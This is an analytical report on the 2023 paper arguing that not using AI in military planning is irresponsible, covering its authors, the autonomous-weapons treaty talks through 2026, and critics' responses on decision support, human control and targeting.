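# "The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military": The Argument of Meerveld, Lindelauf, Postma and Postma, and the Responses to It

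## The paper, its authors and the debate it entered

*The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023) is a six-page paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* by Herwin Meerveld, Roy Lindelauf, Eric Postma and Marie Postma, four researchers in the Netherlands. They conclude that it would be irresponsible and unethical to ignore how artificial intelligence (AI) can make up for the limits of human thinking in military operations, because ignoring it might put soldiers and civilians at greater risk.

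Besides that conclusion, which this report calls the duty claim, the authors make a second, the scope claim. They think the ethical debate on military AI has focused too much on "killer robots" and should cover every step of the military decision-making process, the US Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into a set of orders. They mostly have in mind software for planners and intelligence analysts, and they do not defend weapons that choose their own targets.

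### The authors

Meerveld and Lindelauf wrote the paper at the Data Science Center of Excellence of the Netherlands Defence Academy in Breda, which educates the country's officers. Lindelauf is a former Apache helicopter pilot with master's degrees in aircraft engineering and applied mathematics and a 2011 doctorate in econometrics, according to Leiden University's notice for one of his lectures, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Military Purposes* (2023). He holds chairs in data science in military operations at the Academy and in data science, safety and security at Tilburg University. Eric Postma and Marie Postma work in Tilburg's School of Humanities and Digital Sciences.

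The paper followed two related publications from 2022. In one, Meerveld and Lindelauf reviewed the literature on data science in military decision-making and found that most of it came from the social sciences and that little of it covered the operational and strategic levels of command. In the other, Lindelauf and two colleagues wrote about using data science to plan helicopter missions. In the 2023 paper, Meerveld and colleagues illustrate human bias with a group of helicopter aviators who receive a ready-made list of good battle positions and then judge every other option against it.

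Two of the four authors worked for the armed forces whose use of AI they were writing about. This is no objection to the argument, but it probably explains why so many of the paper's examples come from planning and intelligence work.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats and the four authors call the lethal kind LAWS, short for lethal autonomous weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the law of war, explained how these weapons work in a May 2021 position. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalized "target profile", a description of the kind of thing to hit. The person who activated it does not choose the particular target, and may not know what it is or exactly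 when and where the strike will fall.

AI decision support is software that gathers or analyses information, or recommends an action, while a person formally makes the decision. Much of it is used far from any battlefield. Schraagen (2024) mentions predictive maintenance, logistics, recruitment, training and health monitoring, and expects AI mostly to be added to systems that armed forces already have. Some of it supports decisions about the use of force, and Meerveld and colleagues point to technologies already used to choose a suitable weapon for a selected target and to estimate the harm to civilians.

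An image-recognition program is decision support when it marks a vehicle on an officer's screen and the officer decides whether to attack, but the same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon if its output is connected directly to the launcher.

Meaningful human control requires people to understand the use of force well enough, and keep enough influence over it, to answer for the result. An operator who presses a button with no idea how the system picks its targets would not meet this requirement. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told governments at United Nations talks in Geneva that accountability can be meaningful only where human control is meaningful. In the same address, *Statement on Box V* (2026), it called a user's functional understanding of the system a key part of such control.

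Governments have found it hard to agree on how much control to require. The negotiators' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so the control required depends largely on the context. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, as its delegate explained in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye agreed to the final wording on the understanding that it sets no new legal standard and requires no constant direct control. Meerveld and colleagues want the discussion to turn to AI that remains under "(meaningful) human control", a phrase they do not define; the brackets are in the original.

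### What advocates of bans and limits wanted

Stop Killer Robots says it wants new international law "to ensure human control over force". Its appeals to the public call for a treaty banning killer robots, but the first description is more exact. In its March 2026 statement, the campaign asked for clear rules and requirements on autonomous weapons, and requirements make sense only if some of these weapons remain lawful.

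The ICRC's more detailed proposal, which was almost two years old by 2023, asked states for two prohibitions. The first would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC worries mainly that such weapons strike indiscriminately. The second would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, partly for the ethical reason that sensors and software would in effect take over decisions about life and death. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits on the type of target (for instance, only objects that are military by nature), on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and on the situations of use (for instance, only places without civilians). People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off. The ICRC (2026) was still asking for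 the same two prohibitions in March 2026.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC's approach was nuanced. He placed it between the advocacy groups, some of which sought a total ban, and the US government, which pressed for compliance with the existing laws of war. He also expected that if states took up the ICRC's ideas, the debate would shift to the meaning of words such as "unpredictable", as it largely did.

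Governments were discussing these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members had set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the "GGE on LAWS"), which works by consensus. The group met for ten days in 2022 (GGE on LAWS, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). In 2023, after the paper had come out, it concluded that states should not deploy weapons of this type that cannot comply with the law of war, and should limit the weapons' targets, duration and area of operation (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). This is much weaker than the ICRC's proposal, since a weapon that cannot comply with the law is illegal to use anyway. The underlying disagreement is over whether existing law is enough. Those who want new rules see a gap in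 accountability because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, as the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

The positions differ on a drone that searches for people and attacks them on its own. It would be illegal under the ICRC's proposal and is what the campaign means by a killer robot, but under the experts' 2023 conclusions its legality would depend on whether its users could comply with the law of war. The ICRC's proposal would still allow a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, within the limits on place, time and supervision. None of the three positions covers terrain-analysis software or a program that proposes targets to an officer, because in both cases a person still decides whether to use force.

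A government could therefore adopt every one of these prohibitions and still buy nearly everything that Meerveld and colleagues recommend. They disagree with the campaigners mainly about which uses of AI deserve attention, though the title of their paper suggests a more direct clash. The target-proposing program is awkward for both sides. It supports the paper's claim about the scope of the debate, because it is a use of AI with lethal consequences that the main proposals of the time did not address. But it also means that Meerveld and colleagues were urging armed forces to adopt tools for which none of those proposals offered specific rules. Only the general law of war applied to these tools, and it governs an attack however the attacker planned it.

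### The treaty talks up to late 2026

At the end of 2023 the treaty's members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the resulting draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report contains a description of the weapons, prohibitions based on the existing law of war, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch also found, in *UN Talks on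 Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the text fell short of the progress made but was sufficient to start negotiations. Negotiations did not follow. The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the middle of that week Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but any single country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions",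 and that both had gone from the text by half past three on the last morning.

Throughout, the official talks stayed with weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, but discussion around the talks had begun to cover other military uses of AI. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title. After the review conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle" (quoted in Løvold). Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, with what weapon and with what expected harm to civilians. Some campaigners had thus accepted part of the scope claim, though they wanted restraint in this wider field.

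### The Dutch setting

The paper appeared online on 14 February 2023, the day before the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) opened in The Hague, hosted by the Dutch government. The timing may be coincidence, since the journal had accepted the paper on 27 January and the authors do not mention the summit. REAIM covered military AI as a whole, as the authors wanted the debate to do. South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted a third in A Coruña in February 2026.

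The Netherlands also launched a global commission on the subject, GC REAIM, at the Hague summit. Lindelauf later joined its expert advisory group, whose members are named in the commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025). The commission also published *Context is Everything* (2025), a policy note by Meerveld and Lindelauf.

Dutch defence researchers had been worrying about too little AI, as well as too much, for at least a year before the paper came out. In January 2022 a committee of the national research council NWO selected the ELSA (ethical, legal and societal aspects) Lab Defence for funding. The lab's partners include the defence ministry, the research institute TNO, several universities and the Defence Academy, which Lindelauf represents. According to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague that is also a partner, it is not yet clear which military AI systems are acceptable, or under what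 conditions. Armed forces may therefore use too many systems in too many situations without considering the effects, or they may avoid AI out of ignorance or fear. The lab thinks either mistake can have as yet unknown consequences for the freedom and safety of society.

The lab responded by developing a method for judging each application in context, and its members did not expect any one solution to fit every case. The duty claim is much more general. The authors condemn leaving AI's capabilities unused and make no matching statement about overuse, although they ask elsewhere in the paper for the risks to be examined.

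## The authors' case that not using AI is irresponsible

Meerveld and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The ethical debate on military AI centres on autonomous weapons.
2. Decisions that planners and analysts take long before an attack matter too.
3. These people work slowly, face more information than they can handle, and are prone to bias.
4. AI can save them time and reduce their bias.
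5. The debate should therefore cover every step of military decision-making, and the benefits of AI as well as its risks (the scope claim).
6. Ignoring what AI can do might leave soldiers and civilians at greater risk, and would therefore be irresponsible and unethical (the duty claim).

The authors call their approach consequentialist, meaning they judge a practice by its results, including military effectiveness. Such an argument depends heavily on evidence of AI's actual effects.

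They are probably right about the focus of the debate. The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, also finds that discussions of military AI mostly turn to lethal autonomous weapons. The authors' own evidence is weaker, because they infer that the debate is narrow from the large share of social science in the 2022 review, and a researcher's discipline is a poor guide to the topics they cover. Some work on the earlier stages already existed. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, had asked for attention to the whole targeting process, and in the spring of 2023 Nalin and Tripodi (2023) published an article on the ethics of bringing AI into military decision-making.

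### Decisions before the attack

The seven steps of the military decision-making process (MDMP) centre on the choice of a "course of action", a possible plan for carrying out a mission:

1. Receipt of mission: a headquarters gets its task and alerts its staff.
2. Mission analysis: the staff study the task, the enemy, the terrain and their own forces.
3. Course of action development: they draft several possible plans.
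4. Course of action analysis: they play each plan through against the enemy's likely reactions.
5. Course of action comparison: they weigh the plans against each other.
6. Course of action approval: the commander picks one.
7. Orders: the staff write the orders, send them out and hand the plan over to the people who will run the operation.

The level of detail depends partly on time and resources. Each step has many sub-steps, in which staff produce, for example, a terrain study with recommended battle positions and routes of approach. Much of the material comes from two related processes, the intelligence cycle (which NATO divides into direct, collect, process and disseminate) and the targeting cycle.

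The authors rely mainly on Merel Ekelhof for their account of the targeting cycle. Ekelhof is a legal researcher whose work the Dutch defence and foreign ministries had commissioned, and who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners. NATO's cycle has six phases. The commander sets objectives, and staff then develop a ranked list of targets. They match weapons to the targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units, the units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results. The debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on the fifth phase, when weapons are first fired, but staff have normally selected the target by then. Ekelhof also reports an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. If that is even roughly right, software that determines which images an analyst sees can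 affect who dies, even if it isn't connected to a weapon.

### Human limits and the proposed remedy

People do much of this planning by hand, reading the reports, drawing the maps and compiling the lists themselves. Meerveld and colleagues argue that this takes a long time and leaves plenty of room for bias.

One of the authors' examples of bias is groupthink, in which members of a group settle on a shared view and stop testing it. They write that it typically occurs when intelligence staff analyse and assess what they have collected. Another example is anchoring, the helicopter aviators' habit of judging every option against the list they received first. The authors accept that intuition can work well in planning, but they expect growing volumes of data and time pressure to make bias worse.

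They give no figures for the overload, but Ekelhof does. One person would have needed 24 years of nonstop viewing to watch the video that drones recorded in or up to 2008. The hundreds of American service members who watched such footage could process only 10 to 15 percent of the data, and a single drone feed occupied at least three of them. NATO countries also learned in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. The premise that human planners are slow and overloaded therefore seems sound, at least for intelligence and targeting.

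The authors propose partial automation as a remedy. They cite a NATO research group's finding that AI helps to automate manual tasks, find patterns in complex data and speed up decisions. They also argue that analysts who draw on more information and more perspectives produce less biased intelligence, so computers may reduce bias simply by processing more data.

Meerveld and colleagues want planners to outpace the enemy's "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A staff that saves two hours can attack two hours earlier or use the time to check whether a building still has civilians in it. Only the second use clearly makes civilians safer, and the authors do not discuss how commanders would divide the time.

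The claim about bias is also weaker than it looks. The authors' most specific statement is that automated "analysis of competing hypotheses" can avoid confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. An analyst using this technique makes a table showing whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each rival explanation, then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The authors cite *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a study that randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. The results on confirmation bias were mixed, and the technique may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts skipped some of the steps, which a program would not do, so an automated version might do better, but the experiment gives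 no reason to expect that it would.

### The four quadrants

The paper's only figure crosses human and machine with strength and weakness. The text fills the four quadrants as follows:

| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Strength** | Highly complex tasks, at which people still outperform machines | Large-scale simulation, logical reasoning, transferable knowledge, expandable memory |
| **Weakness** | Limited capacity to process data, limited time, and the biases that follow | Assumptions built into every learning system, and bias in the past human decisions it learns from |

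In the figure, red dashed lines mark the existing literature's focus on machine weaknesses at the very end of the decision-making process, while blue dashed lines mark the scope Meerveld and colleagues would prefer, which covers all four quadrants and the whole process.

The authors treat the quadrants unevenly and give human strength the least attention. They say that highly complex tasks are typically unsuitable for automation, but they do not say which parts of planning they mean, and elsewhere they write that every step of the process "lends itself to automation". Choosing between plans for a battle is presumably a complex task. They may mean that software can help with some part of each step, which would remove the contradiction, but a commander would still not learn from the paper where to stop relying on software.

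Machine weaknesses include two kinds of bias. A program that learns from data needs some assumptions to make predictions about cases it has not seen, and specialists call these its inductive bias. The program may also learn from records of decisions that people made badly. A system trained on the battle positions that the anchored aviators chose, for example, would probably recommend similar positions, but faster. The authors reasonably see a benefit even here, because finding such a bias in the data may reveal past human mistakes, though someone has to look for it.

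The figure also does not account for errors that arise from the interaction between person and machine. If an officer accepts a poor recommendation because a computer produced it, the resulting harm requires both the machine's error and the officer's misplaced trust. The authors do write that AI must work with human decision-makers, and that leaders need to know how a system works, what its decisions are based on and how to handle technical errors.

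### The examples of AI in planning

Many of the examples are only distantly related to an attack. AI can help an analyst study terrain, so that planners can find better courses of action and predict the enemy's most likely one. It can produce a three-dimensional view of a plan that lets staff check lines of sight quickly. In wargames, where staff play through a plan against a simulated opponent, it can help them understand how the opponent might see the situation. Sensors and brain imaging can detect when a planner's mind is wandering or overloaded. The authors also cite civilian software, including a program that routes ships around bad weather, a tool for picking sports teams, and the text summarisers Quillbot and Wordtune. They do not tie any of these examples specifically to receiving a mission, getting the commander's approval or writing orders.

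Three other examples belong to targeting:

- **Target system analysis** is the study of how the parts of an enemy system, such as its air defences, depend on each other, in order to find the most useful things to strike. Meerveld and colleagues suggest that AI could recognise objects in satellite images and predict where enemy troops are and how they will move.
- **Weaponeering** is the choice of the type and number of weapons for a target.
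- **Collateral damage estimation** is the forecast of unintended harm to civilians and civilian objects. The commander uses it to judge whether that harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

Mistakes in this work can do serious harm. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point might start a large fire, endanger the population and damage the plant beyond repair. Analysing such a target can take many months and requires people who know refineries, so better tools could help.

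Meerveld and colleagues cite her for "autonomous technologies currently in use" in weaponeering and collateral damage estimation. She names the Capability Analysis Tool and DCiDE, and introduces the first as an illustration of "simple algorithms that support calculations". She called every such technology autonomous, whatever its sophistication, to avoid a dispute over words. She wrote that no military technology of this kind was yet in use for target system analysis. The examples closest to the attack were therefore calculation aids or proposals, at least in the source the authors cite. A good calculation aid may well save lives, but its record is little evidence of how well systems that learn from data work.

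None of the examples compares planning with and without AI on errors, hours or casualties. They show where armed forces could use AI, which is enough to support an argument about what the debate should cover.

### What the authors concede

Meerveld and colleagues write that autonomous weapons are "generally considered to be illegal and immoral", even though such weapons might reduce risks to military personnel. This overstates the legal consensus, since governments disagreed about the law in 2023 and still do. But their statement shows that they are not arguing against a ban on autonomous weapons. They also report a consensus among policymakers that AI cannot fully replace human decision-making, and they accept that no AI system is free of bias. They come closest to defending a weapon when they remark that some military robots under human control and judgement may be permissible for self-defence.

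Several of their examples are nevertheless close to the use of force. Target system analysis produces potential targets, and weaponeering produces a recommendation on how to hit them. Under the authors' approach, these tools differ from the weapons they set aside because a person stays in control. That distinction depends heavily on what "control" means, which they do not define.

The remark about risks to personnel also raises a problem for their conclusion. If a weapon can make soldiers safer and still be immoral, lower risk does not by itself show that armed forces ought to use a technology. The authors would need to explain why lower risk counts for so much more in decision support. They could answer that a person still makes the decision, but they do not develop the point.

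### From the scope claim to the duty claim

The scope claim is the better supported of the two, partly because it does not depend on AI being beneficial. If planning software affects who lives and dies, ethicists should study it whether it helps or harms, and perhaps more urgently if it harms. Ekelhof accepts the same premise about early decisions but finds it more worrying. She thinks better information could strengthen human control, but also that careless adoption could lead to an "unacceptable loss of control", because each decision in a long chain limits the decisions after it. She thinks tools without weapons may be even more critical for targeting than those with them.

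Meerveld and colleagues claim a duty to use AI only in the paper's last sentence. In the abstract, they make the milder claim that the opportunities of AI "cannot be ignored". In the last sentence, they write that ignoring AI would "potentially" increase risks. But using AI would potentially increase risks too, as their own account of machine bias implies. To get from a possible harm to a duty, they need at least three premises that they do not state.

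Meerveld et al. need to assume that AI would reduce harm on balance. That depends on the number of attacks as well as the accuracy of each plan, because a tool that makes attacks easier to prepare may lead to more of them. Jeff McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, observes that remotely controlled weapons attract democratic leaders who want to fight but whose citizens do not want to risk lives for the cause. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, points out that drones may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would in the same circumstances but more than no attack at all. Planning software could also lead to more attacks. NATO countries that run out of prepared targets have to slow down or improvise. Software that kept the list full might prevent some hasty strikes but also allow a longer bombing campaign. Listing uses of AI does not show which effect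 would be larger.

They must also assume that no simpler remedy would work. This is doubtful for bias. The aviators could write down their own battle positions before seeing anyone else's, and a commander could counter groupthink by telling one officer to argue against the plan. Neither measure is certain to work, but both are simple, and the authors do not compare AI with them. The assumption is much more plausible for overload. General Jack Shanahan, then a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told Ekelhof that there would never be enough targeting staff to meet the demand.

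The authors also need to assume that the military aim is just. Better planning helps an aggressor as much as a defender, and an aggressor who plans well may do more harm. The authors write about "the military" in general, but most of their examples come from NATO countries, and they probably have lawful defence in mind. If so, the duty to use AI applies only to armed forces fighting in lawful defence.

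The authors' wording is unclear about how much they are asking for. They condemn "not using" AI in their title but "ignoring" its capabilities in their last sentence. A defence ministry that tests a targeting program, finds it unreliable and rejects it has not ignored AI, even though it does not use it. If the duty is only to investigate AI, the paper supports it well enough, since a possible benefit is a good reason to investigate. A duty to adopt AI needs all the missing premises. The authors seem to lean towards this stronger duty, because they also conclude that using AI throughout the decision-making chain is "feasible and necessary".

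In *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), a later paper on how to apply principles of responsible use, three of the four authors and Lonneke Peperkamp stress that the relevant norms depend heavily on context and that people are often unsure what responsible use means in a specific operation. This fits the weaker version better, because if responsible use varies from one operation to the next, irresponsible non-use must vary too.

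### Strawser's duty to use drones

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, made a similar argument in "Moral Predators" (2010). He argued that armed forces have a duty to use drones because drones protect their operators. Like Meerveld and colleagues, he treated the failure to use a protective technology as a moral wrong, but he was far more explicit about when the duty applies.

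Strawser began from what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in full. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. The means also must not expose the other person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser added that leaders must protect someone engaged in a justified act as far as possible, provided that the protection does not interfere with that person's ability to act justly. He concluded that leaders must use drones because they give this protection.

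Strawser therefore states that the goal must be good, that the means must not make the world worse, and that the comparison is with other ways of reaching the same goal. According to First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*, he added in a later *Guardian* article that the case for drones holds only if they are more discriminate than less precise weapons that put their operators at greater risk. His critics can dispute whether real drone campaigns meet these conditions, and someone who thinks drones make killing too easy can say which condition fails.

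His factual premise was also easier to defend. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), he saw drones as one more stage in a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies to protect them. A pilot in another country is obviously safer from enemy fire than one in a cockpit over the target. But planning software protects people only if it leads to better decisions and commanders use those decisions to reduce risk.

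One could restate the duty claim on Strawser's model by saying that a commander with a just aim ought to use an AI tool if it would do less harm than the best available alternative, without making unjust attacks more likely. Few critics would object to that in principle, but they could still deny that any particular tool meets the condition, and the six-page 2023 paper contains no measurements that would answer them.

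## How critics and military ethics scholars have responded

Nobody appears to have published an article-length rebuttal of the paper. Researchers who cite it mostly use it for background, and the strongest objections to the duty claim come from scholars responding to other people's arguments. Some of these scholars have nevertheless worked alongside Lindelauf at GC REAIM. Ingvild Bode and Jessica Dorsey, who have both written about the dangers of AI decision support, served with him on its expert advisory group. Jimena Viveros Álvarez, who has criticised the use of AI decision support in targeting, was one of its commissioners.

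### What other researchers take from the paper

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, review the systems that armed forces reportedly use and the arguments for and against them. They draw on Meerveld and colleagues' paper for two points that have little to do with a duty to use AI. They borrow its description of military decision-making as a repeated, logical search for the best course of action, and they cite it when observing that armed forces, like other large bureaucracies, want to work more efficiently.

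Nadibaidze and colleagues share the scope claim, but they credit it to Ekelhof and two other writers, so the 2023 paper probably contributed little to its spread.

Nadibaidze and colleagues disagree with Meerveld and colleagues over the word "support". Terms such as "support", "aid" and "assist" imply that the software improves human decisions, but Nadibaidze and colleagues think that it often seems to weaken the human role instead. They keep the usual name for these systems without assuming that the systems improve decisions.

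They also object that the 2023 paper's four quadrants present human and machine abilities as separate. In their view, a person who works with such a system hands part of the thinking over to it, and it becomes hard to tell whose judgement produced the decision. They call this distributed agency. If a program offers an officer three plans, for example, the officer may never think of a fourth, and testing either one alone would not reveal that loss.

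Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues also cite the paper in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, published in the same journal. They discuss how to turn general principles for military AI into practical terms, a problem the Dutch authors had already taken up.

### A duty to use which AI?

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain that people who discuss military AI rarely make clear which systems they mean, and they list Meerveld and colleagues among the notable exceptions. The 2023 paper deserves this credit, at least in its examples, which name particular planning tasks and tools.

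The rest of Wood and colleagues' argument complicates the duty claim. They think an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, and they compare two intelligence-processing tools. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars, ship-tracking systems and social media, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Clearview AI's program recognises faces using a collection that includes, by the company's own count, 2 billion images from Russian social media. The company took its images from the internet, which may not have been legal, and it is unclear how reliable the program is. These are good reasons to hesitate over using Clearview AI's program, but not to reject one that tracks ships.

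Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody should discuss, criticise or regulate "AI" as such. By the same reasoning, nobody must recommend it as such either, because the merits of one application, such as terrain analysis, do not count in favour of another, such as face recognition. Wood and colleagues quote Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. An army would certainly be irresponsible to do without electricity, but a commander could not work out from this whether to use it for a particular purpose, such as electrifying a fence.

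Three of the Dutch authors gave a partial answer in October 2025. Their paper with Lonneke Peperkamp, *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework, which Meerveld and Lindelauf had already explained in their policy note that May. The framework sorts military operations along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
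|---|---|
| Domain | Land, sea, air, space, cyberspace |
| Type of operation | Offensive kinetic, offensive non-kinetic, defensive kinetic, defensive non-kinetic, service and support |
| Phase of conflict | Peace, grey zone, high-intensity warfare |

"Kinetic" operations use physical force, and the "grey zone" covers hostile acts below the threshold of war. Five domains, five types of operation and three phases make 75 contexts. Meerveld and Lindelauf compare the sea with space to show how the context changes what transparency requires. An underwater vehicle may have to identify a mine within moments from noisy signals, so its operator needs an immediate explanation and a confidence estimate. Satellites usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, which leaves time for detailed audits before and after the manoeuvre.

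One of Meerveld and Lindelauf's longer cases is a software agent that defends an electrical grid against intruders. It belongs to cyberspace, to defensive non-kinetic operations and to the grey zone. The agent watches network traffic and can cut off a compromised part of the network without asking anyone. They draw several requirements from this context. The agent's response must be proportionate, so that it does not raise tensions or violate another state's sovereignty, and it must not disrupt civilian services by accident. The armed forces must cooperate openly with civilian agencies. People often cannot oversee every action in cyberspace, so accountability moves to an earlier stage, when designers must make the agent predictable, explainable and traceable.

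These requirements are sensible, but an officer responsible for the grid would still have many questions. If the compromised part of the network also supplies a hospital, the framework does not determine whether the agent may cut that part off, how certain it must first be of an intrusion, or who is accountable if it is wrong. The case also goes beyond the decision support discussed in the 2023 paper, because the grid agent decides and acts by itself within limits that people set in advance.

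The three dimensions also leave out important facts, such as whether civilians are present. An artillery attack on a column of tanks in an empty desert and one on a command post in a crowded city are both offensive kinetic operations on land in high-intensity warfare, so they share one of the 75 contexts, even though the second puts far more civilians at risk. Meerveld and Lindelauf know how much cities matter, because they discuss Aleppo, Mogadishu and Mariupol in another of their cases. They do accept that the boundaries between categories are unclear and that some missions span several contexts.

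They call the framework "non-deterministic" and leave the guidelines to two further projects. One is a database of AI failures, in which armed forces would separate minor incidents, such as a misread sensor, from grave ones, such as the misfire of an autonomous weapon. The other is a series of structured discussions in which operators, planners, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers would study a particular context, agree on possible courses of action and enter the results in an online repository. The list of participants does not mention civilians from the places where the forces operate, who might also have relevant views on acceptable risk.

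The database is more likely than the other project to help resolve the dispute over the duty claim, because it would collect evidence about how military AI fails in use. A record of AI failures alone would not show whether people do better without AI, so armed forces would also need to record comparable human errors.

### Speed and the approval of attacks

The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey also look beyond autonomous weapons, but they warn against decision support. Their 2024 article, *The "Need" for Speed – The Cost of Unregulated AI Decision-Support Systems to Civilians*, responds to a widespread military ambition rather than to the 2023 paper. Armed forces want what officials call decision advantage, which Bo and Dorsey describe as processing large amounts of information quickly enough to act first, and Meerveld and colleagues want the same for planners.

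Bo and Dorsey worry about "cognitive action bias", the tendency to act even when doing nothing would lead to a better result. The 2023 paper does not discuss this bias. Nadibaidze and colleagues explain that faster decisions are likely to make such biases worse and that they leave people less time to exercise judgement. One American targeting expert told Bloomberg that he could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, a US system that finds potential targets, against 30 without it, which would cut his average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

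The danger comes from combining faster software with pressure to attack more, so even accurate software can lead to more attacks. This objection does not apply to every use of fast software. Some of the humanitarian uses that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe benefit from speed, such as using satellite images to warn civilians to leave a dangerous area.

In her 2024 article for the ICRC's blog, *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez questions whether these systems work well. If she is right that they are ineffective as well as risky, the claim of a duty to use AI fails for targeting even on its own consequentialist terms, because there would be no military benefit to weigh against the harm.

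Nadibaidze and colleagues also quote the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who warns that decision support may make human decisions "too robotic" and turn the operators themselves into "killer robots". If she is right, the worry about killer robots also applies to software that leaves a person in charge.

Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend guidance and training that help people assess a program's output critically, along with international rules or standards, possibly legally binding. They do not call for armed forces to give up decision support. Meerveld and colleagues could easily accept the training, and they also wrote that leaders need to understand their systems. But they did not explain how a planner could act faster than the enemy while carefully examining every recommendation.

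### Is military AI a moral imperative?

Other critics object to the moral case for military AI. In "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, two scholars of the ethics of war, respond to the claim that autonomous weapons would kill more precisely than soldiers, and without anger or fear. They argue that much of the worst killing in history was systematic and dispassionate. Such killing encourages the killers to see their targets as worth less, and wears away the killers' own sense of moral responsibility. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to reproduce both effects and sometimes intensify them.

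Meerveld and colleagues can reply that they do not defend autonomous weapons. They are also concerned with a different human weakness, errors of judgement such as a planner anchoring on the first battle position. It is hard to see what moral value would be lost if software corrected such an error, so the objection has little force against using AI for terrain analysis and route planning.

The concern about systematic killing has more force for software that produces lists of people to attack. An officer working through such a list may come to treat it as a queue of cases to process, even while formally deciding each one. Nadibaidze and colleagues include systematic killing among the ethical challenges of decision support, so the concern already extends beyond autonomous weapons. It is also difficult for a consequentialist to answer. Meerveld and colleagues could count the damage to officers'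 moral judgement as a further harm and weigh it against lives saved, but someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to kill people in this way would not accept the trade, however many lives it saved.

Wood and colleagues list a 2021 work by Schwarz among those raising the concern that decision support may undermine meaningful human control of military systems. This concern matters for the 2023 paper because Meerveld and colleagues rely on human control to separate the tools they recommend from the weapons they reject.

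Nathan Wood, the lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, has answered the critics who demand such control. Writing in the same journal as the 2023 paper, Wood (2026) argues that some versions of the demand are "bans in disguise" because they require a person to guide or supervise the system while it operates, which rules out full autonomy. He thinks people can exercise control beforehand by limiting where and how a weapon operates and what it may attack.

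Wood's main example is an office thermostat. He imagines setting it to keep him comfortable, knowing he can change the setting only in the early morning. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous is due to visit, but Wood forgets to allow for this. He wears a thick sweater that day, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, with bad results for the colleague. Wood argues that he controlled the thermostat throughout and that the moral failure was his. In the same way, he argues, a commander who sets a weapon's limits remains responsible for what it does.

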